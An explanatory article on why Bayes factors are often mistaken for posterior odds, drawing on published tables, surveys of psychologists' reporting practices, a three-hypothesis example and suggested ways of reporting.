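A hypothesis with a prior probability of 90% needs a Bayes factor of only about 2 to reach 95%, which is the strength of evidence that eight heads in ten tosses gave for a biased coin. A hypothesis that starts at 99% can still be at 95% after a study that counted against it. Readers can therefore infer very little about the data from a posterior probability without knowing the prior.

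### How the two numbers came to look the same

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor when the prior odds are 1, as in Jeffreys' standard case. The abstract of Kass and Raftery's article uses that case to define the Bayes factor, as the posterior odds on the null when its prior probability is one half. The definition is correct, but a reader who forgets the condition on the prior will mistake the Bayes factor for the posterior odds in every case.

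Published tables make it easy to forget that the posterior probability depends on the prior odds. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, gives a table with four columns: the difference in BIC (which approximates twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor), the Bayes factor, the posterior probability of the favoured model, and the strength label.

| Bayes factor | Posterior probability | Label |
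|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% | weak |
| 3 to 20 | 75% to 95% | positive |
| 20 to 150 | 95% to 99% | strong |
| above 150 | above 99% | very strong |

The caption does not mention that the probabilities assume even prior odds. Raftery also explains starting "strong" at 20 in terms of posterior odds, by analogy with the intention behind the 5% significance level. As *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* points out, a factor of 20 leaves the rival hypothesis with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, if the prior odds are even. A critic who initially thought the rival four times as plausible as the favoured hypothesis would still give it a probability of 17% after the same evidence.

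Later authors kept the bands but changed the headings. Stylianou, Pickles and Roberts (2013), in *Using Bonferroni, BIC and AIC to assess evidence for alternative biological pathways*, print the same percentages as the "Proportion of correct classification". That heading would be right if each model were true in half of the cases researchers examine, but otherwise the proportion could be much higher or lower. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, an introduction for students, derive the odds rule correctly and warn of misconceptions about Bayes factors, but their table attaches Kass and Raftery's labels to posterior odds and posterior probabilities, with no separate column for the Bayes factor. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), a paper on judging which machine-learning program performs better, also applies Raftery's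 grades to posterior odds. On such a scale, a result can be graded "strong" because the researcher already strongly favoured the hypothesis before seeing the data.

Cosmologists have a similar table. A careful version appears in *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, where the caption says the probability column assumes that the two models start at one half each and that no third model is possible. The review still recommends thinking of the scale as betting odds, and remarks that odds of 150 to 1 would deter many people from a large bet. But a Bayes factor of 150 gives those odds only if the two models started out equally probable.

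Papers that borrow the table can omit the conditions. *One Extension to Explain Them All* (2025) lists the cosmologists' grades and gives the original model a posterior probability of 0.923 for moderate evidence and 0.993 for strong evidence, but the list includes neither condition. Its grades depend only on the absolute value of the logarithm, so they also cover evidence against the original model. Starting from even odds, strong evidence against that model would leave it with a probability of at most 0.7%, not 99.3%.

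*A general Bayesian model-validation framework based on null-test evidence ratios* (2025) also defines its labels on posterior odds, but it avoids this problem with a note in the caption that these odds equal the Bayes factor only if the two models were equally probable beforehand.

### How often researchers make the mistake

Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, examined how psychologists report Bayes factors. Their Google Scholar search in November 2020 returned 408 references. They removed papers on methods, work outside psychology and other unsuitable items, which left 73 empirical papers that used a Bayes factor to test a null hypothesis. They listed eight questionable practices from a pilot reading of ten papers, then checked all 73 papers for each practice.

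Three papers described the Bayes factor as posterior odds. Thirteen of the 73 papers (18%) used it that way, for example by reporting a factor of 5.88 for the null and concluding that the null was about six times more likely than the alternative. Sixty-seven papers (92%) showed at least one of the eight practices, but that figure mostly reflects other faults, such as not justifying the parameter prior (51 papers) or not mentioning that the evidence was relative to a rival hypothesis (44).

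Some of the 13 may only have used loose wording. Wong and colleagues treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable", but statisticians also use "likelihood" for the probability of the data given a hypothesis. An author who wrote that the null was six times more likely may have meant that the data were six times more likely under the null, and a reader cannot tell which the author meant.

Wong and colleagues therefore also invited 579 researchers, most of whom had written methodological or applied papers found in their search, to complete a questionnaire, and 108 did. It described a trial of three new drugs for a deadly virus, in which the Bayes factor for an effect was 2 for drug A, 20 for drug B and 0.1 for drug C. Participants marked each of eleven statements "true", "false" or "don't know".

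According to one statement, an effect of drug B was 20 times more probable than no effect. Twenty-two of the 35 psychologists, 23 of the 57 experts in methodology or statistics, and 3 of the 16 researchers from other fields marked it true, for a total of 48 out of 108 people (44%). Another statement, that the data were 20 times more probable if drug B had an effect, was correct, and 74 people agreed with it. At least 14 people must have agreed with both, although both can be true only if the prior odds are even.

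Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have assumed even odds without saying so. That is a generous assumption for a new drug. If one in ten such drugs worked, a Bayes factor of 20 would give odds of 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%. Assuming even odds also wouldn't justify the answer of the 15 participants who agreed that drug A was a tenth as likely as drug B to have an effect, since the probabilities would then be 67% and 95%.

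The survey probably can't establish the true rate of misunderstanding. Fewer than one in five of the invited authors finished it, and participants could have answered "don't know" either out of ignorance or because they correctly judged the information insufficient. But most participants had written papers on this subject, so ordinary readers probably don't do much better.

In 2024 the same three researchers joined Rink Hoekstra and Richard Morey, the critic of verbal labels, in a larger survey. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for papers from 2010 onwards and kept 167, including those in the first study. All five first marked the same ten papers to agree on how to apply the criteria. This time 22 papers (13%) defined the Bayes factor as posterior odds and 34 (20%) interpreted it as such. Nine did both, so 47 papers (28%) made at least one of these mistakes. One of these papers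 reported a Bayes factor of 3.74, cited Jeffreys to grade it as "some evidence", and then said that the null hypothesis was three to four times more likely than the alternative.

The two samples overlap, so the second survey does not independently confirm the first, but it does show that the problem extends beyond the original 73 papers. The five researchers also suggested explanations but did not test them. The most interesting is that introductions to Bayesian statistics often begin with the complaint that a p-value gives the probability of data under a hypothesis, when scientists want the probability of the hypothesis given the data. A newcomer may conclude that every Bayesian number gives the probability of a hypothesis. The posterior probability does, but the Bayes factor, like the p-value, is based on how probable the data are under the hypotheses.

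### Three or more hypotheses

Even with agreed prior odds, a Bayes factor between two hypotheses determines their probabilities only if one of the two must be true. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, a page from an online textbook, gives the example of missing car keys. Someone may have borrowed them (prior probability 0.4), a thief may have stolen them (0.2), or the owner may have misplaced them (the remaining 0.4). The owner then sees the car in the driveway, which has a probability of 0.25 if a friend borrowed the keys and 0.01 if a thief stole them, so the Bayes factor for "borrowed" over "stolen" is 25.

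This is strong evidence for "borrowed" over "stolen", yet it makes both less probable. Suppose the car would certainly be there if the owner had only misplaced the keys. The general rule is

probability of a hypothesis = 1 / (1 + the sum of the posterior odds of each rival against it).

The posterior odds of "stolen" to "borrowed" are 0.02, and those of "misplaced" to "borrowed" are 4. The probability of "borrowed" therefore falls from 40% to 1/(1 + 0.02 + 4), or 20%. "Stolen" falls from 20% to 0.4%, and "misplaced" rises to 80%.

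The Bayes factor of 25 between "borrowed" and "stolen" is compatible with many other probabilities for "borrowed." If the car had only a 25% chance of being in the driveway when the keys were misplaced, "borrowed" would end at 50%. If that chance were 1%, "borrowed" would end at 94%. The factor is the same in all three cases because only the chance under the third hypothesis changes.

The effect is larger in cosmology, where there can be hundreds of candidate models. *Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (2024) compares 287 models of inflation, the rapid expansion that many cosmologists think occurred just after the Big Bang, and gives each a prior probability of 1/287. Suppose the evidence favored the best model over each of the other 286 by 148 to 1, which is where the cosmologists' "strong" class begins. The probability column in their table would give 99.3%, but the actual probability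 would be 1/(1 + 286/148), or 34%. To reach 95%, the evidence would have to favor the best model over each of the others by more than 5,400 to 1.

All of these probabilities assume that one of the 287 models is right. A researcher who suspects that none of them is right has to reserve some probability for models that nobody has proposed. Those models give no definite probability for the data, so the researcher cannot calculate how the data should change that share.

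### Whether readers should supply their own prior odds

Many Bayesians would reply that researchers should publish the Bayes factor and leave the prior odds to the reader, as forensic examiners leave them to the court. *Bayes in the sky* argues that the factor is what people need to update their beliefs, whatever those beliefs were. A sceptic and an enthusiast can each apply a reported factor of 20 to their own prior odds, but to use a reported probability of 95% they would need to know the prior behind it.

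The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to overstate. *A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs* (2026) does so when it calls the Bayes factor an objective measure of evidence from the data alone. When a hypothesis has an unknown parameter, the Bayes factor also depends on the prior someone chose for that parameter.

Researchers seldom combine the Bayes factor with prior odds. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) notes that prior odds are needed to decide which model is more likely to be true, and quotes an earlier review's finding that researchers "often ignored" them. Of the 73 papers that Wong and colleagues read, 66 gave an exact Bayes factor, but only 7 explained how it relates to posterior odds and only 5 gave the posterior probability of a hypothesis. Only one justified its prior odds, citing the mixed results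 of earlier studies.

These figures describe authors, and neither survey covered how readers used a published Bayes factor. Still, 44% of the questionnaire's participants treated a Bayes factor of 20 as the posterior odds, which suggests that readers given only a Bayes factor and a label will often assume even prior odds without noticing. Even odds are a very favourable prior for an implausible hypothesis.

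### Reporting that prevents the error

The easiest remedy is to change the wording. "The data are ten times more probable under the alternative than under the null" describes the evidence, whereas "the alternative is ten times more likely" describes a belief that requires prior odds. Lakens recommends saying that people should update their belief by a factor of 10. The 2024 survey ends with a checklist that separates evidence from belief, in which prior odds are optional unless the writer wants to describe belief. In that case, the writer should state them and calculate the posterior probabilities. In a table that lists probabilities beside labels, the column can be headed "probability from a prior of 50%".

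Reporting the posterior for several priors lets readers use the result for the prior closest to their own. Sosa and colleagues analyse 49,581 boys and 48,870 girls born in one city and test whether the chance of a boy is exactly one half. The Bayes factor is about 19 in favour of one half, and with even prior odds they report a 95% probability that the chance is one half. Demographers have long known that slightly more boys than girls are born, so many readers would give exact equality a much lower prior. A prior of 10% gives a posterior of 68%, and a prior of 1% gives 16%.

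Another method starts from the conclusion and works out the prior needed to reach it:

prior odds needed = target odds / Bayes factor.

| Bayes factor | Prior needed for 50% | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 24% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 66% | 91% |
| 32 | 3.0% | 37% | 76% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 16% | 50% |

Authors can relate a Bayes factor to a probability without committing to a prior. They can write that a Bayes factor of 10 should make a reader 95% sure only if that reader already gave the hypothesis about a two in three chance. Readers then have to decide only whether their own prior was above or below two in three, which is easier than choosing an exact number.

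A study that compares several hypotheses can report a posterior probability for each one and the priors used. *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association* (2018) notes that researchers usually find these probabilities easier to interpret than Bayes factors because they add up to one. That is an advantage, but it also makes the list of hypotheses look complete when it may not be.

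A similar calculation works for papers that report only p-values. Bayarri and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the Bayes factor from the p-value alone and multiply it by the prior odds. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 against an effect, a p-value of 0.05 can raise its probability to at most about 20%, and a p-value of 0.005 to at most about 58%.
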